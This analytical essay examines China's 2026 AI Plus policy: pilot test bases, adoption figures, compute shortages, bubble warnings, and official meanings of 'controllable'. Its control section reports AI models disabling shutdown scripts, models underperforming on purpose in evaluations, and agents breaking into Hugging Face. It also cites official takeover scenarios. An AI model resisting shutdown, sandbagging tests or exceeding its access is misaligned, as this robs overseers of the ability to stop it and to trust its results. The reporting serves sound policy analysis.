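An official who could choose the measure would report the first or the third. China's official internet research centre, CNNIC, already uses the same Chinese term, 普及率, for a share of the population. By that measure, 36.5% of people used generative AI in June 2025. Counting people is simple but gives little information about factories. To measure AI use there, statisticians could ask a sample of firms how many employees use AI, how often and for which tasks.

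In 2026 the market regulator and the NDRC issued guidelines on AI measurement. According to Huanqiu, they cover algorithm performance, computing efficiency and data quality. Such tests can show whether an agent works, but not how many people use it.

### What measure 10 adds and what it repeats

The leadership wants AI to transform traditional industry, and it wants people to use more connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. Connected cars exchange data with roads, other vehicles or their makers, and AI phones and computers can run some models without a data centre. The 2025 programme already listed these devices, though it referred to "intelligent robots" in general. Measure 10 specifies humanoid robots and leaves out smart home equipment and wearables.

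The second sentence, on basic theory, core technology and the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, isn't new either. It comes word for word from the Party's October 2025 recommendations for the five-year plan, which *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (Cao Zhiyong, Ling Jiwei and colleagues, 2025) quotes. The 2025 programme covers all of this in more detail, including AI chips, a national computing network, data labelling and ways to pay the owners of data.

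In the third sentence, the leadership asks for "high-value" uses of AI and for national pilot bases, where companies test AI before they rely on it. The State Council had already ordered pilot bases in 2025. Measure 10 adds that their location should suit local conditions, in line with the rest of the Opinions. The last sentence is about safety.

So measure 10 adds very little to the list of tasks. Its main effect is to give them higher political rank, because the Central Committee has now joined the State Council in asking for them. It omits the penetration targets and a 2025 request for rules that tolerate failed trials of AI applications. The second omission could matter to officials, because the same document makes them answerable for major losses.

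### How a pilot base works

Pilot testing (中试) is the stage between a laboratory experiment and full production. *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026), a news item on a base for industrial software, compares it to a public driving school, where AI practises and takes its exams before it enters a factory.

In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, Xu Mengzhou and Pan Jiadong (徐梦周 and 潘家栋, 2026) list the services a base should offer, from working out what a company needs to checking the result in its production process. The base in Ningbo, a port city in Zhejiang province, is the only national one for petrochemicals. Work there goes roughly as follows.

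1. **Choose a task.** The base and a company look for a problem that other plants share, such as planning production or recognising the state of a catalyst from images.
2. **Prepare the data.** Engineers turn plant records into a "high-quality dataset", which officially means industry data that developers can use directly to train a model and that improve its performance. Ningbo's city government and a national data institute are building a laboratory for this, which will help producers such as the refiner Zhenhai to diagnose and clean their data.
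3. **Adapt a model.** Developers train it on the industry's data and connect it to the tools it needs.
4. **Test it in a working plant.** People still carry out the final operation, because a wrong decision at high temperature and pressure could cause an explosion.
5. **Spread what works.** The base turns a proven method into a standard or a package for other plants. Xinhuanet's *这些展板里，藏着AI发展“下一站”的答案* (2026) describes the same path at Zhejiang's six bases.

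Companies seldom want to hand over their data, so the Ningbo base trains models jointly with them, shares the intellectual property and divides the income by contract, according to Zhejiang Daily's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026). A manager there said companies want to use AI but don't dare to use it lightly.

The base presented its first results on 11 September 2026. Zhejiang Daily lists a general model for the industry, a knowledge base of chemical properties, an agent that reads images of a catalyst, and early applications in production planning and plant safety. The base reported that its tests had clearly raised efficiency, but the newspaper gives no figure. According to the city's news site, Ningbo's Party secretary, Wang Cheng, visited on 3 December and asked for more datasets, models and solutions that others can copy.

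The economic case for such a base is that companies can share costs. 华尔街见闻 quotes Liu Zhenzhong, a researcher at an NDRC institute, as expecting the bases to cut companies' trial costs sharply. Suppose an inspection model costs 2 million yuan to develop and saves a plant 200,000 yuan a year. A plant that pays for it alone recovers the money in ten years. If twenty plants share the development cost and each spends another 100,000 yuan adapting the model, each pays 200,000 yuan in total and recovers it in one year. But if the plants differ so much that each must spend 1 million yuan on adaptation, recovery takes five and a half years. The bases are therefore most useful to industries whose plants are similar.

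China now has more than 30 national bases, and provinces and cities are building their own. Xinhua reported the launch of one for steel in Nanjing in June 2026. Xu and Pan see early problems: bases with much the same functions, weak management, and no clear way to earn money. They trace these to poor links with industry and demand, and they advise places with little industry to use a neighbour's facilities instead of buying a full set of their own. Computing hardware is expensive to maintain, and a base's technology can become outdated soon after it opens. The programme is supposed to reduce wasteful trials, but it could create duplicate bases to run them.

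### The manufacturing and agent documents

On 7 January 2026, eight ministries and agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), published a plan for the industrial part of AI Plus, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications that other companies can adopt. They encourage local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the price of computing time and models for companies. They also call for small models suited to narrow industrial jobs.

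These targets are easier to check than the 70% rate, but they count only what developers supply, and developers could supply a thousand agents whether or not manufacturers use them.

A second 2026 document, from the internet regulator, the NDRC and MIIT, covers AI agents. The consultancy China Policy summarises it in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The agencies name 19 uses, including smart manufacturing, energy, farming and finance. They also set safety rules and plan common standards so that agents from different companies can work together. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads the document as a push towards the 70% target, aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies. Beijing can most easily tell these organisations to adopt new technology, so adoption could rise quickly among them while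 small private factories lag behind.

### What the adoption figures show

In November 2026 state television reported more than 1,000 AI applications in 20 industries since the start of the year, and over 100 industrial agents that officials had selected for wider use. If those agents count towards the manufacturing plan's 2027 target, China had reached about a tenth of it with a little over a year left.

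The broadcaster's main example was a steel mill that uses AI to weigh and cut billets, which are semi-finished steel bars. Engineers trained the system on five years of production records and 2,000 pieces of advice from veteran workers. The cut billets are now within 0.2% of the intended size. The company has gained more than 200 million yuan, which the report attributes to cheaper ironmaking and lower fuel use. Both come before billet cutting, so other changes at the mill may account for much of the gain. The report leaves out how long the saving took and what the system cost.

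An example from Ningbo is more clearly misleading. On 20 October the NDRC published its first 136 major national "application scenarios", settings in which companies can try new technology. One is a project at Ningbo-Zhoushan port to test driverless trucks and an industry model. Zhejiang's provincial government reports that the project saved about 20.9 million yuan in transfer costs in nine months. But the government attributes the saving to a shared container yard, which cut handling steps from nine to seven and which a port could set up without AI.

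Many other figures are for planned projects. In May 2026 Ningbo published a list of 106 AI applications that 47 large companies planned to build, and matched them with 138 suppliers, according to the newspaper 中国发展改革报. The city has a sensible six-step method for such projects, from redesigning the work process to training the organisation to run the system. A simple survey would still count a company as an adopter if it skipped those steps and bought a chatbot.

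Smaller firms have more trouble with AI. ifeng's *宁波这场大会，让AI走出“云端”，走进“产线”* (2026) reports a talk by Wang Ziyi, of Ningbo's expert committee on smart manufacturing, who said that AI services are in short supply and that companies differ widely in their ability to use them. Some technology also fails outside the laboratory. Zhejiang Daily describes a robotics start-up whose machine never missed an object in the lab but kept missing them on a production line.

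Accuracy scores are more precise, though they don't measure productivity either. A chemical-engineering model developed by the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics with iFlytek and Alibaba Cloud answered about 82% of text questions correctly in a specialist test, according to China Science Daily. If a job needed five correct answers in a row and the errors were independent, the model would finish about 37% of such jobs without a mistake, which is a good reason to keep an engineer in charge. Cai Minjie (蔡敏婕, 2026) reports higher scores at the national medical base in Guangzhou in *国家人工智能应用中试基地（医疗领域）形成84个垂类模型矩阵*, with at least 95% accuracy in diagnosing some skin diseases. But that figure comes from an event where the base presented its own results.

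None of this shows whether AI has raised productivity across Chinese industry. National productivity data arrive years late, and the next economic census will cover 2028. Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied American manufacturers using data from before ChatGPT and found that productivity tended to fall at first after a company adopted AI, then improve later as the company reorganised its work. If Chinese factories follow the same path, the programme could produce weak results in 2027 and still eventually succeed.

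### Does using AI improve the technology?

In the Beijing News version of the interview, the NDRC official argued for pushing AI into use now because China has a complete range of industries, a huge market and many settings where it can be applied. The official said practical use would make the technology improve faster, which would in turn create more uses for it.

Robots are the best evidence for this. Staff at the national robotics base in Hangzhou find that a machine may lose its grip if someone turns the object or dims the light. Engineers are unlikely to think of every such problem in advance, so they learn from each failed trial. The base has also tried putting recording headsets on cleaners to collect data on real work. Cars produce far more data. The carmaker Geely has more than ten million connected vehicles and over 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) of stored data, which it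 can search for rare situations on the road. Larger production runs should also make robots and cars cheaper.

The argument is weaker for general-purpose models. Training on furnace records can improve a model's predictions about one mill, but probably helps very little with law or mathematics. Developers improved language models for years with larger training runs and better algorithms before many factories used them. Companies also keep their data to themselves, so what a model learns in one plant may never reach another. The Ningbo base's method of sharing models instead of data could help if enough companies agree to it.

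A fair test would compare similar technologies and check whether the ones Chinese companies used more heavily improved faster. Counts of applications can't show this. The leadership does not seem to rely on the argument alone, since it also calls, in measure 10, for breakthroughs in basic theory.

### Chips and weak returns

The strongest doubts about AI Plus concern computing power and money. Chinese companies have limited access to the most advanced chips, partly because of US export controls, and agents need a lot of computing power. An agent that calls a model fifty times to finish a job uses roughly fifty times as much as a chatbot that answers once. The supply is also uneven. Geely's computing centre has a capacity of 23.5 exaflops, more than six times the 3.66 exaflops of high-performance computing that Ningbo lists for the whole city, though the two figures may not use the same standard.

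Chip shortages can exist alongside idle computing centres. A central province planned three centres with capacity far above local demand, but surplus ordinary chips there would not help a laboratory that needs the most advanced ones.

Supporters can reply that most factories don't need a frontier model. Ningbo promotes "five smalls" to its smaller companies: small applications, datasets, models, agents and tools. A camera that checks textiles for flaws needs far less computing than a system that designs a chemical plant, and vouchers can cover part of the cost. This answers the objection fairly well for inspection and cutting, but less convincingly for agents that must plan long tasks. The State Council wants adoption of such agents to reach at least 70% by next year, though it is unclear what the percentage measures.

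Cheap models would not guarantee large productivity gains. If agents took over work that makes up 5% of the economy's production costs and did it 25% more cheaply, total costs would fall by 1.25%. Spread over five years, that would add about 0.25 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which was recently about 1.7%. This would be a worthwhile gain, but not by itself the "large rise" called for in the Opinions. A rise of that size would require applying AI to much more of the economy's work, or using it to help companies invent products and processes.

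Weak demand further reduces companies' return on AI. A factory that cannot sell what it already makes gains nothing from an agent that raises its output, so it has to recover the expense by cutting costs. If its competitors buy the same agent, they may all pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. Productivity would still rise, as the leadership wants, but the companies paying for the AI would gain little profit and have less reason to buy more without subsidies.

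## Whether the bubble warning applies to AI

If factories earn little from AI, the companies that build data centres, chips and robots for them may struggle to recover what they spend. The Opinions promote these businesses and also warn against bubbles, without calling AI a bubble or exempting it from the warning.

### Who has to obey the warning

One reading is that the warning covers AI projects like any others. It comes after all 19 measures and singles out no industry, and the ban on misusing policy applies to anything officials do "in the name of" new quality productive forces. In the Beijing News interview, the NDRC official listed driverless vehicles, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces among the new fields that AI is opening up. These belong to the emerging and future industries that the official said too many regions had put in their plans.

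The other reading is that the leadership was addressing local officials and meant to leave AI companies and markets alone. In the text Xinhua released, the sentence on bubbles follows an instruction to "all regions and relevant departments", and the next sentence concerns leading officials. Neither mentions companies, investors or share prices, and the leadership assigns no financial regulator to look for bubbles. Measure 8 instead calls for private investors to keep increasing their investment in future industries, measure 10 for more computing power, and measure 16 for share listings by good technology companies.

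The readings can largely be reconciled, because one concerns which industries the warning covers and the other concerns who must obey it. The wording suggests that the warning covers a broad range of industries but binds only officials, not companies. A mayor who builds a computing centre without customers risks punishment, but the internet company Alibaba does not if it builds one with its own money. When a city's investment fund buys a stake in a robot maker, the warning applies to the city's decision to invest but not to the company's decision to expand.

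The warning still covers a lot of AI spending. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan in AI that year, including about 400 billion from government. If that split is roughly right, officials control more than half of the money.

### What financial officials said in 2026

Wu Qing, who chairs the China Securities Regulatory Commission, did not call AI a bubble in his 6 June address to the fund industry's association, according to the remarks East Money published. He told fund managers to stop betting on single sectors, to stop launching funds when the market is high, and to curb hype about fashionable concepts. He probably had AI shares partly in mind, since they were in fashion, but he described AI as a technology that needs better financial support and as a tool that fund companies could use. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, drawing on agency reports,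 nonetheless ran the story under a headline meaning "China warns of an AI bubble".

Eleven days later, at the Lujiazui Forum in Shanghai, Wu said the regulator would open the "fifth listing standard" of the city's STAR Market to AI companies, according to ifeng. This standard lets companies with important technology but no profits yet sell shares if they have an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan and some interim results. He promised support for listings in embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), and severe punishment for anyone who uses technology as a pretext for hype or market manipulation. The two speeches suggest that he wanted more AI companies on the market and less speculation in their shares.

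Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of the central bank, was more worried about a crash. Yicai Global's *China Should Keep Policy Tools in Reserve to Address AI Investment Risks* (2026) reports his speech at the Bund Summit in Shanghai on 22 October. He wanted China to study the risks, draw up contingency plans and keep policy tools ready for turmoil from the huge flows of capital into AI. He said so much money is involved that a small failure could set off a crisis and force the government to support the economy and rescue some financial institutions. He also questioned how far future AI models and applications will depend on the data centres that investors are paying for. Zhou has retired, so this was advice, not policy. He did not recommend stopping the investment, and he warned against relying too heavily on administrative measures when price changes could help the economy adjust.

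Xiao Yuanqi is a serving deputy head of the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers. On 3 November he told a summit in Hong Kong that global investment in AI was "overly concentrated", according to AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026). The article does not quote him on Chinese companies in particular.

Other Chinese warnings also concern markets abroad. An editor's note in China Economic Times in August cited high American technology valuations and looser monetary policy worldwide. Bilanz's *Chinesische Hedgefonds warnen* (2026) reports that two of China's best-known hedge fund managers called the AI boom in global shares a bubble. These statements are poor evidence that Beijing considers its own AI industry a bubble.

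### Xiao's argument

Xiao's remarks contain a chain of four claims:

1. Capital is pouring into technology, and especially into the leading firms.
2. These firms' leverage (their debt relative to what they own) has risen, which may fuel expansion that is too fast.
3. Traditional companies have to pay more to borrow, so they reinvest less.
4. Credit risk therefore grows, because weakened companies are more likely to default.

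The concentration of capital is easiest to confirm in the United States. The table uses the 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October, and older announcements for China's two largest private spenders.

| Company | Planned capital spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 2026 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 2026 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 2026 |
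| ByteDance | 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | 2026, as planned in late 2025 |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) | three years from 2025 |

The four American companies plan to spend up to $740 billion. Goldman Sachs expected in late 2025 that China's top internet companies would spend a little over $70 billion on data centres in 2026, about a tenth as much. The comparison is rough, because the American totals include warehouses and other spending that has little to do with AI, and the Chinese companies may have raised their plans since.

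Lower spending does not prove that Chinese companies are more careful. Tencent, another large internet company, spent less in 2025 than it had planned because it could not get enough chips. A smaller boom can also be a bubble if companies build far more than customers will pay for.

Private money is nevertheless moving into Chinese AI quickly. ifeng counts nearly 600 funding rounds in the first quarter of 2026, worth more than 110 billion yuan, up about 185% from a year earlier. At that pace, the annual total would be about 440 billion yuan. Chinese banks made about 16 trillion yuan of net new loans in 2025, so AI funding on this scale is too small to leave the rest of the economy short of capital.

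### Share prices

Some valuations are hard to justify by the companies' current business. Zhipu, which develops language models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about HK$51 billion, nearly 150 times its 2024 revenue. It lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024. In August 2025 the chip designer Cambricon was worth around 100 times the revenue it expected for the year, and it warned investors that its share price might have moved away from fundamentals.

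Buyers rushed into new chip shares too. Moore Threads closed its first day on the STAR Market in December 2025 at more than five times its issue price, and its rival MetaX closed its first day later that month at nearly eight times. These jumps somewhat exaggerate investors' enthusiasm, because Chinese companies often sell new shares below what the market would pay. Only a small part of the stock trades at first, so a modest number of eager buyers can push the price up sharply.

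High prices may still prove justified. If a company's revenue doubles every year, a share price equal to 150 times its current revenue is less than five times its revenue five years later. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than forty times that of a year earlier, though from a tiny base. But very few companies keep doubling their revenue for five years, and investors who pay such prices for a whole group of companies are in effect betting that most of them will.

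### Debt, borrowing costs and credit risk

An inflow of capital raises leverage if companies borrow the money and lowers it if they sell shares. If a company with assets of 100 billion yuan and debts of 20 billion borrows another 30 billion to build data centres, its debts rise from 20% to about 38% of its assets. If it raises the same amount by selling new shares, they fall to about 15%. Chinese start-ups raise most of their money by selling shares, so their boom can ruin shareholders without much damage to banks.

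The larger companies do borrow. Alibaba raised $3.2 billion from convertible bonds in September 2025, mostly for its cloud business, and spent about 22 billion yuan more than it took in that quarter. Fast delivery also contributed to the shortfall, and the company still had more than 570 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments. American spending has strained company finances more. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the build-out had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so their operations no longer cover their investment. Both started with large profits and fairly little debt, so they can afford losses that would bankrupt a smaller borrower. Xiao's claim about leverage is therefore well supported for the United States but only partly for China.

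His claim about borrowing costs does not fit China well. Interest on new loans to Chinese companies averaged about 3.1% at the end of 2025, down from a year earlier, and in June 2026 Wu still described interest rates as low. Banks have shifted their lending towards technology. Loans to small technology companies grew by about 22% in the year to September 2025, compared with less than 7% for all loans. But this did not raise borrowing costs for other companies, because demand for credit was weak.

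Debt is costly for traditional manufacturers mostly because their selling prices are falling. If a steelmaker pays 3.1% interest while its selling price falls by 1.9%, its debt costs about 5% a year measured in steel. Less investment in AI would hardly change that, except perhaps where AI helps factories add to the oversupply.

The American evidence on borrowing costs is mixed. In September 2025, after two years of heavy AI spending, financially sound US companies could borrow at close to the smallest premium over government bonds since 1998. Data centres buy huge quantities of electricity, power equipment and memory chips, and competition for these may hurt other businesses more than borrowing costs do. A phone maker that has to pay more for memory, for example, is worse off even if its interest rate stays the same.

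Credit risk could grow without any of this. In China the more likely source is AI infrastructure, because city-owned companies build computing centres with bank loans that they may be unable to repay if customers don't come. Abroad, some of the risk may lie outside the banks. At the Lujiazui Forum, the Nobel laureate Eric Maskin said that leverage had reached a historic high among hedge funds, private equity funds, insurers and other institutions that bank rules do not cover. In an interview there with 每日经济新闻, he said that AI might already be building up a financial bubble. He described a different mechanism from Xiao's, in which many traders relying on similar AI tools would make the same trades and amplify every swing in the market.

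### Idle computing centres

Underused local computing centres are the best Chinese evidence of wasted AI investment. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. In July, Reuters reported that centres in operation were using only 20–30% of their capacity and that developers had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. The monthly rent for a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips had dropped from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

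Many of these centres stood in remote western regions with cheap power. Their owners expected customers to use them for training large models, which can be done almost anywhere. Demand then moved towards everyday use of finished models, which needs quick responses and so works better near large cities. Some owners also bought chips that developers found hard to combine into one large system.

Demand has since grown enormously. China's National Data Administration put daily use at about 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in early 2024 and at more than 140 trillion in March 2026. That month Alibaba Cloud announced price increases of up to 34% for some AI computing products, which would have been difficult if suitable capacity had been plentiful. The utilisation figures from 2025 may therefore be badly out of date. But high demand at Alibaba's data centres does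 not mean that unsuitable centres in distant provinces are being used, and as recently as June 2026 there was a new scandal over the central province with three planned centres and few digital companies.

The national computing network in measure 9 can help a centre with good chips and too few local customers, but it can't do much for one whose equipment nobody wants. The NDRC official also called for coordinated construction of computing facilities.

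### Humanoid robots

Beijing has applied the word "bubble" to a branch of AI most clearly in the case of humanoid robots. On 27 November 2025, almost a year before the Opinions, the NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao said that China had more than 150 humanoid robot makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. She said that fast-growing frontier industries have to balance speed against the risk of bubbles, and warned that a flood of very similar products could squeeze out research. She promised better rules for companies entering the industry and for weak ones leaving it.

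The industry ministry, MIIT, gave a slightly lower count in January 2026 of more than 140 makers and over 330 models. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped roughly 9,400 of those. Even if the other 138 or so Chinese makers had shipped all the rest, they would have averaged only about 26 robots each.

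The industry has far more makers than the present market needs, which is normal when nobody yet knows which design will work. The car industry also began with hundreds of small makers. Who buys the robots is a better sign of trouble than how many companies make them. Unitree's share prospectus shows that most of its humanoid sales went to research and education, and several large orders at its rival UBTech came from local centres that collect data to train robots. Schools and laboratories are real customers, but they can't support 140 companies for long. If city governments both subsidise the makers and buy their robots, sales figures are poor evidence of whether a factory would pay for one.

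By September 2026, enthusiasm had cooled. 新浪财经's *2026外滩大会观察* (2026) said in its headline that embodied AI was starting to squeeze out its bubble. A month later, the leadership still promoted the industry, listing robots in measure 7, embodied AI in measure 8 and humanoid robots in measure 10, but did not indicate how many makers it would tolerate.

### Telling a bubble from early investment

Early losses are normal in both a bubble and a sound investment. An investment is sound if customers can pay enough to cover its cost before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete.

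A hypothetical computing centre costs 1 billion yuan, lasts five years and needs 50 million yuan a year to run. It would earn 500 million yuan a year at full use and today's prices. The results below exclude interest.

| Use over the five years | Rental price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 25% | Steady | Loses 625 million yuan |
| Rises from 20% to 100% in equal steps | Steady | Gains 250 million yuan |
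| Rises from 20% to 100% in equal steps | Falls 30% a year | Loses about 606 million yuan |

In all three cases, the centre would be at least three-quarters empty in its first year, so low use alone is weak evidence of a bubble. The investor needs good reasons to expect customers and has to allow for computing becoming cheaper later. Signed contracts with nearby companies are a good reason to expect customers, while the national AI plan alone is not.

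Some AI products still have few customers. At the Inclusion conference in Shanghai in September, four senior executives from payments, phones and AI discussed purchases made by AI agents. Only one had ever completed such a purchase, according to 新浪财经. This is a small anecdote, but all four had good reason to try the technology.

The uncertainty is much greater for the economy as a whole. Liu Yuanchun, president of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told the same conference that estimates of AI's contribution to annual TFP growth over the next ten years range from 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points, as Jiemian reports. The estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about which tasks AI can take over, and Liu advised against believing any of them completely.

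China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025. If it would otherwise stay at that level, AI would add about 5.4 trillion yuan of output over ten years under the lowest estimate and more than 100 trillion under the highest. Spending 650 billion yuan a year on AI, the middle of Bank of America's range for 2025, would total 6.5 trillion over the same period. This spending could therefore fail to repay its cost or repay it about sixteen times over, and nobody can yet rule out either result.

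Liu thinks an AI bubble is nothing to fear as long as it leaves real productive capacity behind. The usual example is the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when companies laid fibre-optic cable and went bankrupt, but later companies made good use of it. AI investment may leave less behind. Buildings and power connections last for decades, but chips account for much of the cost of a computing centre and can be outdated in about five years. If customers arrive after that, the owner will have to buy new chips.

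## What "safe, reliable and controllable" means

Measure 10 says AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The Opinions do not define these words, so readers have to infer their meaning from how officials use them elsewhere.

The first word, 安全, means both safety from accidents and security against people who intend harm, according to a translators' note to the State Council's 2025 AI Plus programme. A model can therefore be unsafe in this sense even when it does what its owner wants. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

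A reliable system gives correct results and keeps doing so when conditions change. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, acknowledges that no model fully meets this standard. It says that models' decisions are based on statistics, so they cannot be absolutely reliable.

An expert committee under the science ministry gave the clearest official account of "controllable" in ethical norms it issued in 2021. Under these norms, people must be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop the system at any time.

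The opposite term, 失控 ("loss of control"), is vaguer. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of it for AI in Chinese writing and drew two meanings from ordinary usage. The first is that a machine stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, like a robot arm that swings wildly, even if a worker can cut the power. The second is that people lose the ability to operate and manage the machine, as with a trading program that works as designed but that nobody can switch off.

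### Four kinds of control

English reports on Chinese AI policy often use "control" for four different things:

- People can direct an AI system and stop it.
- The state decides what AI may say and how people may use it.
- Companies prevent accidents and misuse.
- China can build and run AI without foreign chips or software. The Chinese term for this is 自主可控, "independent and controllable".

The NDRC official used both Chinese phrases in a single paragraph of the interview in Beijing News. The official called for "independent and controllable" basic hardware and software when discussing technology, then said of safety that AI itself must be "safe, reliable and controllable". The first phrase is about who can cut off China's supplies, and the second is about how AI behaves and what people do with it.

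Chinese documents also group these subjects together. The chapter of Framework 3.0 on AI's inherent risks covers models that ignore shutdown orders, models that produce illegal content, and foreign governments that cut off chips and software. All three count as problems of 安全, so the confusion does not come only from English-language reporting.

The table applies the four senses to invented cases. The first three systems run on Chinese hardware.

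| Case | Can people stop it? | Does it follow the state's content rules? | Has the company prevented harm or misuse? | Can China run it without foreign suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disables its own shutdown script | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gives forbidden political answers | Yes | No | No, under Chinese rules | Yes |
| A factory model misjudges a temperature and ruins a batch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
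| A well-tested model runs on American chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

#### The agent that evades a shutdown

The first case has happened in tests. Framework 3.0 describes reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Framework 3.0 concludes that such behaviour threatens the "interruptibility" of AI and makes safety tests less trustworthy.

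A working stop button would not be enough to control an AI agent, because the agent can do a lot before anyone presses it. If an agent carries out ten operations a second and an engineer takes a minute to notice a problem, the agent has already completed 600 operations. The May 2026 rules on AI agents therefore call for developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it, and recovering afterwards. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

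#### The chatbot with forbidden answers

China has regulated chatbots' political content since August 2023, when interim rules on generative AI took effect. The rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard required developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those it was tested on.

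A chatbot may fail this test and still be under human control, because its operator can switch it off in seconds. The test does not cover whether a model would disable a shutdown script, so a model that passes could still do so. Good results on content are therefore very weak evidence that people can control a more capable system.

#### The factory model

Framework 3.0 lists wrong decisions by the model, sensor errors, faulty control programs and broken hardware as risks of AI that works in the physical world. Any of these can disrupt production or injure someone, and in a connected factory one failure may spread to other machines. For this reason, the petrochemical test base in Ningbo leaves the final operation to people.

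Chinese courts are also starting to distinguish software from machines. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI liability. For software-based generative AI, a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. The standard is stricter for robots and other embodied AI. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the heavier the duty of care on its developers and providers relative to its users.

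#### The safe model on foreign chips

The last case fails only on independence, but officials can present that as a safety failure too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the American chip company Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Framework 3.0 lists both hidden access in chips and a cut-off of chip supplies as risks.

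Moving the model to Chinese chips would protect it from American export controls but would not make it easier to stop, since a model can disable a shutdown script on any brand of chip.

Independence can conflict with the other kinds of control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, help China because no foreign company can withdraw them. But TC260 points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China, and Beijing could not recall it.

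The same drafters say closed models have the opposite weakness, because outsiders can hardly check their safeguards. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate. More tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

### Where the sentence came from

The October 2026 sentence, 28 characters long in the Xinhua text of the Opinions, repeats word for word the end of one Xi used on 25 April 2025. He told a Politburo study session on AI to improve laws, policies, rules of use and ethical norms, to build systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" goes back at least to July 2017.

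| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's national AI plan | AI is to develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way |
| October 2018 | Xi, at an earlier Politburo session on AI | Study and prevent risks; ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable |
| April 2025 | Xi, at the second session | Laws and norms, the three systems, and the formula |
| August 2025 | AI Plus programme | The formula under global governance; the three systems in a separate item on security |
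| October 2025 | Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan | The passage on AI governance keeps the laws and norms but leaves out the systems and the formula |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Shanghai | The formula for China's own AI; "human control" as the aim for all countries |
| October 2026 | The Opinions | The three systems and the formula |

The leadership's recommendations for the five-year plan use the first half of Xi's sentence, on laws and norms, and the Opinions use the second half. The NDRC official gave the full list, covering both halves, in the interview. The fact that measure 10 doesn't mention laws is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has lost interest in legislating on AI.

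The sentence appears in a new context, however. The State Council's 2025 programme applied the formula to international cooperation and listed the three systems among the supports for AI Plus. The Opinions, issued jointly by the Central Committee and the State Council, make both part of the domestic AI Plus campaign. Officials told to promote AI in factories now find the safety requirement in the same paragraph as that order. This raises the requirement's political standing a little but adds no test that a model has to pass.

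The Opinions kept the older and broader formula in October 2026, although stronger wording was available. In the speech that Xinhua published on 17 July, Xi called on countries to build legal, monitoring, warning and emergency systems so that AI would "always remain under human control". He also said that measures to prevent loss of control need to improve in time as the technology advances faster. TC260 copied the passage about human control into Framework 3.0 in September. The drafters may simply have wanted to quote Xi's instructions for China instead of his message to other countries, so the choice doesn't prove that they were less worried.

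### What officials have said about losing control

Chinese regulators described the risk of an AI takeover well before the Opinions. The first version of the framework, from September 2024, said that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), the government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. The drafters added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, which might come before the AI gathers resources and seeks power. They also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human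 survival.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in governance thinking, China Daily reported. Wang said the main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. That overstates the shift, because most of the framework still deals with more ordinary risks, such as false output, data leaks and cyberattacks.

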